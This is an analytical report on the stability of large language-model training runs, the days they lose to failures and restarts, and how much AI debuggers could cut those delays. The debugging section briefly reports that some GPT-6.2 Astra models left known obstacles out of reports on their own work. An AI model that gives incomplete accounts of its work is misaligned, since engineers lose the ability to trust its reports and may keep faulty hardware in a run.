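Some models apply QK-norm to all the attention heads in a layer together, which limits their combined size but lets one head grow while the others shrink. If one of 32 heads accounted for nearly all of the combined size, its queries and keys could each be about 5.7 times the normal size, and its attention scores about 32 times. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of imbalance in models trained with Muon. Applying QK-norm to each head separately stopped the growth.

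#### Kimi K2's optimizer

Moonshot's Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model unrelated to K2-Horizon, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot used the Muon optimizer because models in earlier tests had learned more from the same amount of data with Muon than with Adam. But Muon made attention scores more likely to grow out of control, and in a trial with a 53-billion-weight model they quickly passed 1,000.

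Moonshot couldn't use QK-norm in Kimi K2 because the model's type of attention doesn't fully reconstruct the keys during inference. It also rejected capping the attention scores, because the products of queries and keys can still grow too large before the cap applies.

Its solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each update, it looks up the largest score, S, that each attention head produced during the step. If S exceeds a limit of 100, it normally multiplies both sets of weights by

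√(100/S)

If an attention head's largest score is 400, QK-Clip halves the head's query and key weights, which reduces the score to 100 for the same inputs. It doesn't change the other heads.

In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads exceeded the limit at least once. After that, every head stayed below it, so QK-Clip made no further adjustments.

Moonshot didn't train a second trillion-weight model without QK-Clip, so we can't tell how many spikes QK-Clip prevented. Whether a run has spikes also depends on how they are defined. Moonshot plotted the loss at every step after the very beginning of training and saw no spikes. The K2 Team's measure would flag a jump of only 0.06 in K2-Horizon, which might not stand out on such a plot. Even so, a run with no visible spikes is a big improvement on one that needed 40 rollbacks.

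QK-Clip should add little computation because the model already computes the attention scores, although Moonshot doesn't report timings. In a pair of small models with three billion weights, a stricter limit of 30 made no noticeable difference to the loss or to test results.

Clipping can harm a model that already relies on large scores. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* tested clipping while training a finished model further. The largest score stayed within 1% of its original value without clipping, so clipping was unnecessary. With the paper's own optimizer, clipping made the results worse because later updates kept shrinking the clipped heads.

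### Penalising large output scores

QK-norm and QK-Clip don't control the scores in the output layer. Many teams keep these in check with z-loss, a penalty that they add to the ordinary loss:

penalty = λ · (log Z)²

Z is the sum of e^score over all possible tokens, and λ is usually 0.0001. With two tokens whose scores are 0 and 1, log Z is 1.3 and the penalty is 0.0002. If both scores drift down by 1,025, as in the earlier rounding example, the penalty rises to about 105. Training therefore pushes the scores back long before they drift that far.

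Marin tested z-loss and found no sign of harm, so it made the penalty part of its standard recipe. It also used z-loss to stop output scores from growing late in training, when the learning rate was falling. Chen and colleagues cite more recent tests in which Marin's latest recipe worked substantially worse without z-loss.

A run may need both kinds of protection. Marin's 32B model had z-loss but still spiked until it got QK-norm. Chen and colleagues' small models all had QK-norm, yet some diverged because of their output scores.

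At the highest learning rate Chen and colleagues tested, models trained with Adam diverged even with z-loss and carefully chosen settings. Using a simpler optimizer for the output layer kept training stable and gave a competitive final loss, but that layer then needed its own learning rate.

### DeepSeek's 2026 models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports that rollbacks weren't enough. Going back to a checkpoint restored training temporarily, but the spikes kept returning. The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion weights and trained on 33 trillion tokens.

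Like Kimi K2, it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The engineers found that every spike involved extreme values in these layers, and that routing seemed to make those values more extreme.

Anticipatory Routing, one of DeepSeek's remedies for loss spikes, chooses the experts for each token using weights from several steps earlier. The system fetches each batch early, makes and stores these choices, then uses the current weights for the rest of the calculation when the batch's turn comes. This may keep a bad update from immediately changing which experts receive which tokens, but DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why the method works.

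Anticipatory Routing makes training take about 20% longer while it is on. Leaving it on for all of a run that needs 90 productive days would add 18 days, so DeepSeek turns it on only after a spike. Its software detects the spike, rolls training back a short distance, uses Anticipatory Routing for a while and then returns to normal training. DeepSeek calls the total overhead negligible but doesn't say how often Anticipatory Routing was on. If it were on for 5% of the 90-day run, it would add about one day.

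The other remedy was to limit the extreme values directly. Each expert multiplies two sets of numbers. DeepSeek kept one set between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10 throughout the training of both models. It reports that neither remedy made the models worse, but it doesn't publish a comparison.

DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, with 671 billion weights, had finished training without any rollbacks, according to *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online guide. Like Marin's move from 8 to 32 billion weights, this suggests that a method that kept one model stable may not be enough for a larger one.

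## How many days whole runs have lost

Few teams have published enough to reconstruct the timeline of a large training run. One of the fullest records is for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that Meta trained on 992 A100 GPUs. Its public log covers 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, but Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's lead author, says the run took 56 days. At full speed, the same computation would have taken about 34 days.

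### OPT-175B

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers during the run, which used 124 at a time. Because the replaced servers far outnumbered the manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically 70 or more times.

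That makes about 105 restarts, an average of one every 13 to 14 hours, but they came in clusters. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of training systems, mentions more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period.

The loss also diverged repeatedly. OPT-175B's training calculations used FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds very small gradients to zero. To prevent this, the training program multiplied the loss by a scale factor, which it lowered whenever the enlarged gradients overflowed. The factor often fell sharply toward zero before the loss diverged. Engineers therefore restarted from checkpoints where it was still at least 1, using a lower learning rate. Early in the run, they also reduced the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3. They briefly replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, but training soon stopped making progress.

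Meta put the total computation at 4.30 × 10²³ operations, and each GPU reached up to 147 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the run needed

4.30 × 10²³ / (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.95 million seconds ≈ 34 days

The run therefore lost 22 days if it lasted 56, or 29 if it lasted 63. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a course text that draws on the team's logbook, quotes a cost of $2,500 for every hour the machines stood idle. At that rate, the lost days would have cost between $1.3 million and $1.7 million.

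The estimate is probably too high, because 147 trillion operations per second was the GPUs' best speed, not their average. If they averaged 10% less while training, the run needed 38 productive days and lost 18 to 25 days. Nobody has explained the one-week difference between the two calendar figures. The extra week could include the team's eleventh run, which it abandoned before starting a twelfth with different settings.

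Hardware failures probably account for only part of the lost time. If they accounted for all of it, each of the 105 restarts would have set the run back 5 to 7 hours on average. The divergences also delayed the run, because after each one it went back to an earlier checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many steps it had to repeat.

### Did failures take 56% of the time?

The survey makes a stronger claim about OPT-175B, that handling failures wasted 56% of the total training time. It compares an ideal training time of about 25 days with an actual time of about 57. The difference of about 32 days is 56% of the actual time.

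The 56% can be calculated from the survey's own figures. Meta also published a progress note when the run was 56% complete, but the match looks like a coincidence rather than a misreading of the note.

The 25-day estimate may be too low. It assumes that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work backward through the model. For 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, that comes to 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which would take 25 days at 147 trillion a second per GPU. But large runs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again while working backward, which adds two operations per weight for each token. Eight operations bring the total to 4.2 × 10²³, and the remaining parts of the calculation bring it close to Meta's 4.30 × 10²³.

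So Meta's total appears to include the repeated calculations. Its measured speed probably includes them too, in which case 34 days is the right figure and 40% of the 57 days were lost. If the measured speed leaves them out, the right figure is 25 days.

Besides time lost to failures, the 40% includes the steps the team repeated after changing the learning rate and any time the GPUs ran below their best speed.

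### BLOOM on the same type of chip

BigScience, a research collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, on 384 A100 GPUs from March to July 2022. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives a training time of about three and a half months, or roughly 106 days, and a total of about a million GPU-hours. That total is 384 GPUs multiplied by the calendar time, so it can't be used to work out how many hours were productive.

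The method used for OPT-175B gives a rough estimate of the days BLOOM lost. At eight operations per weight per token, training on 350 billion tokens took 4.9 × 10²³ operations. At OPT's best speed, BLOOM's GPUs would have finished in 101 days, which leaves only about five lost days. Both the calendar time and the token count are rounded, so the true loss could easily be near zero or twice as large.

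BLOOM's run completed 1.6 to 1.8 times as much training per GPU per calendar day as OPT-175B's. This comparison is more reliable than either estimate.

BLOOM had fewer failures than OPT-175B. The survey reports one or two GPU failures a week for BLOOM, or about 3 to 6 per 1,000 server-days, while OPT-175B had about 13 to 15 hardware restarts per 1,000 server-days. The BLOOM team also kept 32 spare GPUs and trained in BF16, which can represent much larger numbers than FP16. Hugging Face credits BF16 with turning a potential nightmare into a fairly smooth run.

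Before BLOOM, the team had spent several months trying to train a model with 104 billion weights in FP16. The loss kept diverging, and the model was a complete failure. FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,000, so even the result of 300 × 300 is too large for it. BLOOM's three and a half months don't include the time spent on this earlier model.

### SmolLM3's trillion discarded tokens

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, on 384 H100 GPUs in 2025. Training began to slow down within hours of the first launch. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) traces the slowdown to two faults.

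The 24 terabytes of training data nearly filled the shared storage system, which started moving parts of the data to slower storage during training. Engineers then copied the full dataset to every server's own disks. Copying it to a replacement server took an hour and a half, so they kept one spare server with the data already loaded.

The slowdowns continued, and engineers could reproduce them on any single server, which ruled out a broken machine. The program that feeds data to the GPUs was building an index that grew with the planned number of steps. Earlier tests had used about 32,000 steps and the real run had about 3.2 million, so the tests had barely shown the problem. The team switched to an older data-feeding program, found that it didn't shuffle the data properly, reshuffled everything in about an hour and launched again.

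This time the loss fell smoothly, but the model was learning too slowly. After about a trillion tokens, it scored worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, although SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion weights.

The cause was a bug in tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights across several GPUs, two in SmolLM3's case. Each GPU should have drawn its own random starting weights, but both used the same random seed, so the two halves of the model started out correlated. The team confirmed this by training a 1.7-billion-weight model with and without tensor parallelism. The loss was consistently higher with it.

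Engineers fixed the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores. They then restarted training from scratch, because the model was on course to be no better than SmolLM2 at nearly twice the training cost.

Hugging Face says it lost seven days to the restart, three on all 384 GPUs and four on half of them. The final run took another 30 days. The team expected 13,500 to 14,000 tokens a second, which must be the rate per GPU, since the run would otherwise have taken about 25 years. At that speed, 11 trillion tokens take about 24 days, so the final run lost about six days to node failures and other delays, though some of that difference may be rounding or slower training on long texts at the end.

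### Marin's discarded final stage

Marin's 32-billion-weight model is known for its loss spikes, but it lost more time to two mistakes with its data.

The team trained the model on Google's TPUs in 2025, at first on chips that Google could take back at any time. Recovery was almost automatic when Google took chips back, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). When such chips became scarce, the team moved the run to a reserved block of 1,024 older TPUs.

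After the bad spike near step 80,000, the team tried several repairs that failed, then added QK-norm to the partly trained model. The discarded repair attempts took a few thousand steps, according to Marin. Restarting from scratch would have thrown away 2.7 trillion tokens of training, or 42% of the finished model's total.

The larger loss of time came at the end. Between steps 160,000 and 192,000, the team lowered the learning rate and added better data. It then found that this data included questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The questions were in a different format from the standard test, and on the standard version the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison.

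The shuffling was faulty too. To save memory, the software calculated each passage's place in the order with a formula:

position = (a · x + b) mod N

N is the number of passages, x is a passage's original number, and a and b are fixed. With ten passages, a = 3 and b = 0, passages 0, 1, 2 and 3 move to positions 0, 3, 6 and 9. With a = 1, they don't move. An unlucky choice of a can therefore leave similar passages close together. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted but the loss on held-out data didn't, which suggested that the run had reached a stretch of unusual data.

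The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated all 32,000 steps with cleaner data and a better shuffle. The average score on 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2.

Marin reports steps and tokens but not dates. The discarded stage used about 2 × 10²³ operations. If the TPUs ran at 40 to 50% of their rated speed, a typical range for a run like this, the stage took 17 to 21 days.

### GPT-4.5

In April 2025, three of the people who built GPT-4.5 described the work in a discussion that OpenAI published. They didn't give the number of chips or the dates of the run, so outsiders can't calculate how many days it lost. They said more about how they prepared for the run.

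Work on GPT-4.5 began about two years before its launch, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, a summary of the discussion. ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI did several large test runs before the final one. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and hardware as GPT-4 (quoted in the online notes *GPT-4.5*).

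A bug in torch.sum, the basic PyTorch function for adding up numbers, still turned up in the final run. With certain data, the function took a rarely used code path and read the wrong part of memory, which caused several seemingly unrelated symptoms. Timewell, a Japanese consultancy, writes that the engineers first suspected more complex parts of the program and that the real cause was last on their list.

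Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the results of the faulty code as silent errors that took extensive debugging. A chip computing wrong numbers would produce much the same evidence, but replacing machines would not have helped here because every chip was running the same code.

Only the part of the two years of preparation that held up the final run counts as serial delay, and OpenAI hasn't said how long that was. During those two years, researchers also had to choose the data and design the model, and OpenAI trained and released other models.

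### The runs side by side

Large companies usually publish a run's effective training time ratio, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, instead of a calendar of the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta achieved more than 90% over 54 days of Llama 3 training, even though maintenance interrupted the run at least once a day. The run therefore lost less than 5.4 days in that period, mostly to hardware problems. With 466 interruptions in total, the average loss was under 17 minutes per interruption.

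ByteDance's best figure is 97% productive training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, a loss of 2.7 days. Salpekar and colleagues report 95 to 97% for Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs. That job had 678 interruptions, at about 9.2 a day, which implies that it ran for about 74 days and lost 2 to 4 of them.

Meta's figure may not count repeated steps as lost time. At 9.2 interruptions a day, a loss of 3 to 5% comes to only 5 to 8 minutes per interruption. With a checkpoint every 33 minutes, Meta's usual interval, the run would repeat about 17 minutes of work per interruption, which alone would take 11% of the time. Either the job saved checkpoints more often or the 95 to 97% includes repeated work. Kokolis and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of productive time is open to interpretation.

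A run can lose time while its cluster is up, for example by repeating old steps or waiting for an engineer, so uptime percentages don't measure how much time the run lost. China Telecom's TeleChat2 models trained on a cluster with weekly uptime above 99%, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). The longest unbroken training session lasted 12 days.

In the table, the figures for OPT-175B, BLOOM, SmolLM3 and Marin are estimates from the calculations above. The second-to-last column scales each run's lost time to a run that needs 90 productive days.

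| Run | Chips | Calendar days | Productive days | Days lost | Lost per 90 productive days | Main known causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Nov 2021 to Jan 2022) | 992 A100 | 56–63 | about 34 | 22–29 | 58–76 | Hardware, divergence, running below best speed |
| BLOOM (Mar to Jul 2022) | 384 A100 | about 106 | about 101 | about 5, very uncertain | about 5 | GPU failures |
| Llama 3 405B (published 2024) | 16,384 H100 | 54 | more than 48.6 | under 5.4 | under 10 | Hardware, maintenance |
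| ByteDance (published 2025) | 9,600 GPUs | about 90 | about 87 | 2.7 | 2.8 | Hardware, code changes |
| Meta's later job (published 2026) | about 32,000 GPUs | about 74 | 70–72 | 2–4 | 3–5 | Hardware |
| SmolLM3, final run only (2025) | 384 H100 | 30 | about 24 | about 6 | about 22 | Node failures |
| SmolLM3, with the restart | 384 H100 | 37 | about 24 | about 13 | about 49 | Bug in tensor parallelism |
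| Marin 32B, discarded final stage only (2025) | 1,024 TPU v4 | not published | not published | 17–21 | 15 | Test questions in the data, poor shuffling |

The three largest runs lost the least time or close to it, although failures become more frequent as a run uses more chips. Their owners had automated recovery, whereas OPT-175B's engineers had to do at least a third of their hardware restarts by hand.

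The table probably understates how much time loss spikes can take. K2-Horizon's rollbacks discarded at least 3.9% of the steps in its largest model's final history, but the K2 Team doesn't report how much calendar time they took.

### Rare losses that ETTR misses

Routine interruptions are frequent and short, so their total is fairly predictable. A restart from scratch may never happen, but a single one can lose more time than all the routine interruptions together. SmolLM3's developers discarded one trillion tokens of training out of a planned 11 trillion. In a run that needs 90 productive days, the same share is about eight days, three times the loss from hardware failures and code changes at ByteDance's rate. Finding the bug that forced the restart takes more time.

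The effective training time ratio (ETTR) usually covers only the run that produced the finished model, so it leaves out days lost to earlier, abandoned attempts. SmolLM3's final run was productive for about 80% of its 30 days. If the seven days of restart and debugging all fell outside that run, training was productive for about 65% of the full 37 days.

The gap is wider for OPT-175B. The team had 1,024 GPUs for three months, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, but only about 34 days' worth of computation went into the finished model, under 40% of that time. Some of the rest went into useful experiments, but the team also lost several early runs to a bug in its own tensor parallelism code. Hugging Face found a different bug in its tensor parallelism code four years later.

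These bugs waste a lot of time because training appears to work. SmolLM3's loss kept falling and its test scores kept improving, and short trials with the same bug had given sensible results. Hugging Face noticed only because it had saved checkpoints from a similar, older model and could compare scores at the same stage. A lab training a new kind of model, or a much larger one, may have nothing suitable to compare it with.

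Ordinary software tests catch some of these errors. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* recommends automatically checking small parts of the code, then running a brief trial on real data before the full launch. A useful test for SmolLM3 would have compared a model split across GPUs with an unsplit one, as the team eventually did. Its data-feeding problem would have shown up only in a trial with the full step count and the full dataset.

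The time lost also depends on how much of the old run the team can keep. SmolLM3's fault was in the starting weights, so it affected the whole run. Marin could add QK-norm to a model that was already 42% trained, and after the data mistakes it could repeat only the last sixth of the run. If Marin's run had taken 90 days, restarting from scratch at the bad spike would have lost more than 37 days.

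It is less clear whether preparation counts as lost time. SmolLM3's experiments before and during training, together with the restart and debugging, used 161,280 GPU-hours, or 58% as many as the main run. Most of this was ordinary research, and a team that skipped it might have had to restart more often.

### Which runs get published

Nearly all of these records come from runs that produced a finished model. The failed 104-billion-weight model is an exception, and we know about it mainly because the same team later trained BLOOM and wrote about both. Companies have little reason to announce runs they abandon, so the average time lost across all large runs is probably higher than the table suggests, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

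Successful teams also choose what to report. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says in its summary that a model with 400 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens with no loss spikes. A team with dozens of spikes would be less likely to put the count in its summary. *Salamandra Technical Report* gives 36 and 49 days of effective training for its two smaller models and says hardware failures made the real time slightly longer, but doesn't give the real time.

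Open projects may be biased the other way. Hugging Face and Marin published their mistakes so that others could learn from them, and both had small teams and partly untested software. A company that trains large models all year has probably fixed many of the bugs that affected SmolLM3. But it also runs its systems at sizes nobody has tried before, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

*LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week on 480 GPUs. That is about 2.4 per 1,000 server-days, close to Meta's rate on 32,000 GPUs, so the smaller cluster had far fewer failures per week. The team kept four spare servers to replace the ones that failed.

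*Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports how much time was productive in training six content-recommendation models, before and after engineers worked to reduce delays. Figures from before such work are rarely published, and these appeared only alongside the improved ones. At first, 59 to 85% of the time was productive, and recovery from failures was the largest loss for all six models, at 43 to 74% of the lost time. After the improvements, 80 to 93% was productive. These jobs differ from language-model training, and the percentages include the time to start and shut down each job. Shutdown alone took up to 55 minutes.

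## How much of the delay AI debuggers and faster thinking could remove

AI systems can now find most of the bugs in a test built from real failed experiments at a leading laboratory. A good debugger can shorten the time spent working out what is wrong with a large training run, but it doesn't make a checkpoint reload faster. How much sooner the run would finish therefore depends on how much of its lost time is spent on diagnosis.

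### Reading the logs

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes an early AI debugger at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The debugger used GPT-4 to work out why training jobs had failed on two clusters with 4,704 A100 GPUs in total. About 40% of all jobs on those clusters failed.

A job can leave hundreds of megabytes of logs, and the error messages in them may be side effects of the real fault. One example log contained a communication timeout, a CUDA error and several general runtime errors, but only the CUDA error was the cause. Engineers commonly search logs with hand-written patterns, which becomes impractical when errors can appear in so many combinations.

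The Shanghai system splits the work between two agents. While a job runs, the Log Agent writes patterns that filter out routine lines, such as the loss at each step. It reads each piece of the log several times, and another language model votes on the results. Ordinary software then compares the remaining errors with rules from past failures. If no rule fits, the Failure Agent looks for the lines that show the cause, decides whether the user's code or the infrastructure is at fault, and suggests a remedy. Once the problem is solved, it writes a new rule, so diagnosing the same failure again won't require a language model.

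For a hardware fault, the system uses the diagnosis only to choose which test to run. To find a server with a bad connection, for instance, the system divides the servers into pairs and has each pair exchange data. If a pair fails, the system matches both of its servers with servers that passed, and the faulty one fails again. GPT-4 isn't involved in either round, so a better model wouldn't make them faster.

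Hu and colleagues report that the system cut manual intervention by around 90%, but they say they did not assess this rigorously because they were still improving parts of the system. The figure also describes the engineers' workload rather than the hours of training saved.

### OpenAI's debugging tests

OpenAI tested its models on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of internal problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The company replaced the test in 2026 after a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Scores are therefore hard to interpret, since a model may have failed because it lacked the necessary information.

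OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the replacement test, which contains 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. Each had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. The test also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour by an AI model, or a badly designed training environment, without being told what to look for.

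This is strong evidence that AI can do much of the thinking in debugging, but weaker evidence about large training runs. Researchers eventually solved all 41 bugs, so the test excludes any they couldn't solve. The score also doesn't measure how long Astra took, or how a wrong diagnosis would have affected a run paused for debugging. In a separate test, Astra improved the training of a small language model on a single GPU, but OpenAI cautions that this doesn't demonstrate an ability to design or operate training runs at the largest scale.

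Progress in 2026 was quick. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of the three new models "High", a level in the company's risk framework, for AI self-improvement. In September, GPT-6 Astra's debugging score was still below the company's guideline for that level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach it.

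The same review also quotes a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. If a debugging agent can't read the logs from one server and doesn't mention it, engineers may keep a faulty machine in the run.

Agents also still need supervision. Gear Live (2026) reports OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, whose agents did about 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human work. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. An agent that needs help overnight may have to wait until someone is awake.

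None of these results measures how many days an AI debugger has saved on a large run. The 78% is a score on old bugs, and the 90% from Shanghai is an informal estimate. OpenAI also expects that better debugging could speed up research dramatically.

### Thinking, machine time and physical work

A stopped run can be waiting for three quite different things:

| What the run is waiting for | Examples | What would shorten the wait |
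|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Reading logs, forming hypotheses, deciding how far to roll back | Faster or better debuggers, human or AI |
| Machine time | Replaying steps to test a hypothesis, reloading a checkpoint, repeating lost steps | Faster software and chips, fewer tests, more frequent checkpoints |
| Physical work | Replacing a GPU, a cable or a power supply | Spare machines, more technicians |

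Time spent waiting for an engineer to see an alert belongs under thinking, because an agent that is always on duty could remove it.

Suppose that thinking makes up a share h of the delay and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. Then

remaining delay = (1 − h) + h/s

as a fraction of the original. If thinking is half of the delay and becomes ten times faster, 55% of the delay remains. Even with instant thinking, half would remain. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

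The debugging score allows a rough guess at s. Imagine an AI debugger that solves 78% of problems ten times as fast as an engineer and leaves the other 22% to people. If all the problems take people equally long, the thinking time falls to

0.22 + 0.78/10 ≈ 0.30

of what it was, so s is about 3.4. If the AI solved its share instantly, s would still be only about 4.6. The real value could be lower, because the problems that the AI can't solve are probably the ones that take people longest, and engineers may also lose time following a wrong diagnosis.

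#### A routine run

At an effective training time ratio (ETTR) of 97%, a run that needs 90 productive days loses about 67 hours. Nobody has published how much of such a loss is thinking time and how much is machine time, but ByteDance's three-month run on 9,600 GPUs gives a rough indication. It lost about 65 hours over 175 incidents. Of these, 148 were either deliberate code changes or faults that software resolved by removing machines.

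If those 148 incidents took five minutes each, they took about 12 hours in total, and the other 27 would have taken about 53 hours, or two hours each. In that case, h for the whole run was about 40% if half of those 53 hours went into thinking, and about 20% if only a quarter did.

Most routine recoveries now require little thinking. An engineer once had to read the error message, choose a machine to remove and restart the job. Simple rules now do this in seconds, so a cleverer system would have little left to speed up. Meta's experience with Llama 3 supports this, since only three interruptions in 54 days needed significant manual work.

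#### A three-day hunt for a faulty chip

Thinking can take up much more of the delay with silent data corruption, because engineers may suspect the software for days first. If the run stops for 72 hours, with 48 hours of thinking, 20 hours of tests, and 4 hours to restart and repeat lost steps, then h is 48/72, or 67%.

In other investigations, tests take most of the time. If engineers suspect the hardware from the start but the fault rarely appears, thinking might take 18 hours and machine time 54, so h, the share of time spent thinking, is 25%.

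The table gives the hours that would remain in each case:

| Case | Share that is thinking | Original delay | Thinking 3.4× faster | 10× faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine run, low estimate | 20% | 67 | 57 | 55 | 53 |
| Routine run, high estimate | 40% | 67 | 48 | 43 | 40 |
| Hunt, mostly thinking | 67% | 72 | 38 | 29 | 24 |
| Hunt, mostly tests | 25% | 72 | 59 | 56 | 54 |

The shares are assumptions, so the hours are only as accurate as those assumptions. But in every row, most of the possible gain comes from the earlier increases in speed. Going from 3.4 to 10 times faster thinking saves between 2 and 9 hours, and going from 10 times faster to instant saves at most another 5.

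Even with the higher estimate, instant thinking would shorten the routine run only from 92.8 days to 91.7. An AI debugger could help more with debugging hunts, saving a day or two each time one happened.

### Better tests instead of faster thinking

The formula treats machine time as fixed, which is too pessimistic about a good debugger. A better hypothesis can make some tests unnecessary.

Consider the ByteDance GPU that spoiled only one of 50 small training runs in the tests by Lei and colleagues. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a fault at least once, engineers would need about 149 runs, because

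1 − (1 − 1/50)^149 ≈ 0.95

If each run took five minutes, the 149 runs would take more than 12 hours. More machines wouldn't shorten this, because engineers can test all the suspect GPUs at the same time but still have to do the faulty GPU's runs one after another.

A better-designed test can be much quicker. Lei and colleagues eventually used one that repeated only the faulty type of calculation, without training a model. An AI debugger with information about many earlier cases might suggest such a test on the first day.

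To include this, let t be the share of the delay that goes into tests, r the share that goes into restarting and repeating steps, and k the factor by which better ideas reduce the testing:

remaining delay = h/s + t/k + r

Suppose that in the hunt with 48 hours of thinking, thinking becomes ten times faster and better-chosen tests cut testing time to a quarter. The delay is then 4.8 + 5 + 4, or about 14 hours, down from 29 hours with faster thinking alone. The better tests save 15 hours, whereas instant thinking would have saved only another 5.

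The same applies to rollback decisions. K2-Horizon's largest model resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier one let training continue. An agent with permission to go further back might have done so after the third or fourth failure, which would have saved the time spent on dozens of failed attempts that each used the whole cluster.

Automatic retries also wasted machine time on the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*. The 69 failed attempts, at about 11 minutes each, would add up to nearly 13 hours. Some of these jobs had faults that no restart could fix, and an agent that recognised this could have stopped retrying sooner. Engineers weren't obviously better at recovering jobs, since only 12.5% of manual recoveries succeeded, although they may have dealt with harder cases.

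### The case for removing most of the delay

When a diagnosis is slow, the best response may be to resume training without the suspect machines, as ByteDance's SDCHunter does within an hour. In the 72-hour hunt, that would cut the delay to about one hour, whereas instant thinking would cut it only to 24. The engineers could then take another week to find the bad chip without delaying the model.

Technicians can also do physical work while training continues if the owner has enough spare machines. Epoch AI considers a cluster of a million GPUs, or 125,000 servers, in which 20 servers fail every hour. If each takes a day to replace, about 480 are out of service at any time, so a reserve of that size would be less than 0.4% of the cluster.

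That reserve is slightly too small, because 480 is only the average number of servers missing. If failures are random, more than 480 would be missing about half of the time. A reserve of about 530 would be enough 99% of the time and would be only 0.4% of the cluster. If replacements took two days, the reserve would need to be about twice as large. Buying this many spares is cheap compared with stopping the rest of the cluster, so technicians' speed needn't limit the run.

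AI could help most before a run starts. Engineers have already saved a great deal of machine time by planning ahead, as ByteDance did with the set-up of its communication groups. Better choices about the model can also prevent loss spikes, and Kimi K2's changes to its optimizer may be why it had none. A laboratory with thousands of AI engineers could look for such improvements throughout its software while an earlier model is still training, without holding up any run.

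An AI reviewer might also have caught the random-seed bug that forced Hugging Face to restart SmolLM3. If an agent had flagged the poor scores after 100 billion tokens of training instead of a trillion, the team would have discarded a tenth as much training. But scores that early are noisy, and the difference might not have stood out yet.

Hugging Face fixed the bug within a day of seeing the poor scores, so noticing the problem sooner would have saved much more time than diagnosing it faster. The closest published test of how well a model notices problems is probably the six OpenAI tasks that give it no hint about what to look for.

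If prevention, spares and later diagnosis all work, the remaining delay is mostly restarts and repeated steps, which frequent checkpoints and elastic training can also reduce. On this view, AI debuggers would mainly speed up the engineering that raises a run from 90% to 97% or 99% productive time, and would help little after that.

### Why some delay would remain

Experience with one cluster only partly prepares engineers for the next. *From Detection to Recovery* describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on 60 servers with Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which were new at the time. Some of the team's software didn't yet support the new chips properly. Going from 16 to 60 servers cut the training speed by 22%, from 5,500 tokens a second to 4,267, until engineers changed how the GPUs shared the model. At one point, the run took more than eight hours to start because processes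 were competing for access to the training data.

The storage system also had a bottleneck that appeared with about 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. More thinking about the small tests would not have revealed it directly, although a good engineer might have predicted it. Finding the cause took data from five organisations that together ran the servers, storage, software and training. An AI debugger with access to only one organisation's logs would have faced the same obstacle as the people.

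In a test on about 98,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers also found delays they hadn't expected, and they had not yet been able to check their fixes at full scale. More engineers, or faster ones, would still have had to wait for the same cluster.

Predicting failures is hard because there are so few examples to learn from. The operators of the 504-GPU cluster searched 751 kinds of measurement for early signs of ten GPU failures, and no single measurement gave a consistent warning across different types of failure. A combination of several might work better. A smarter analyst would learn more from the same ten failures, but would still have to wait for more failures to be sure.

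#### Tests that need the real run

A remedy for a loss spike may appear to work for thousands of steps before failing, as Marin's first repair did. If a remedy fails after 3,000 steps, finding that out takes more than a day and a half at the speed estimated for Marin's discarded final stage.

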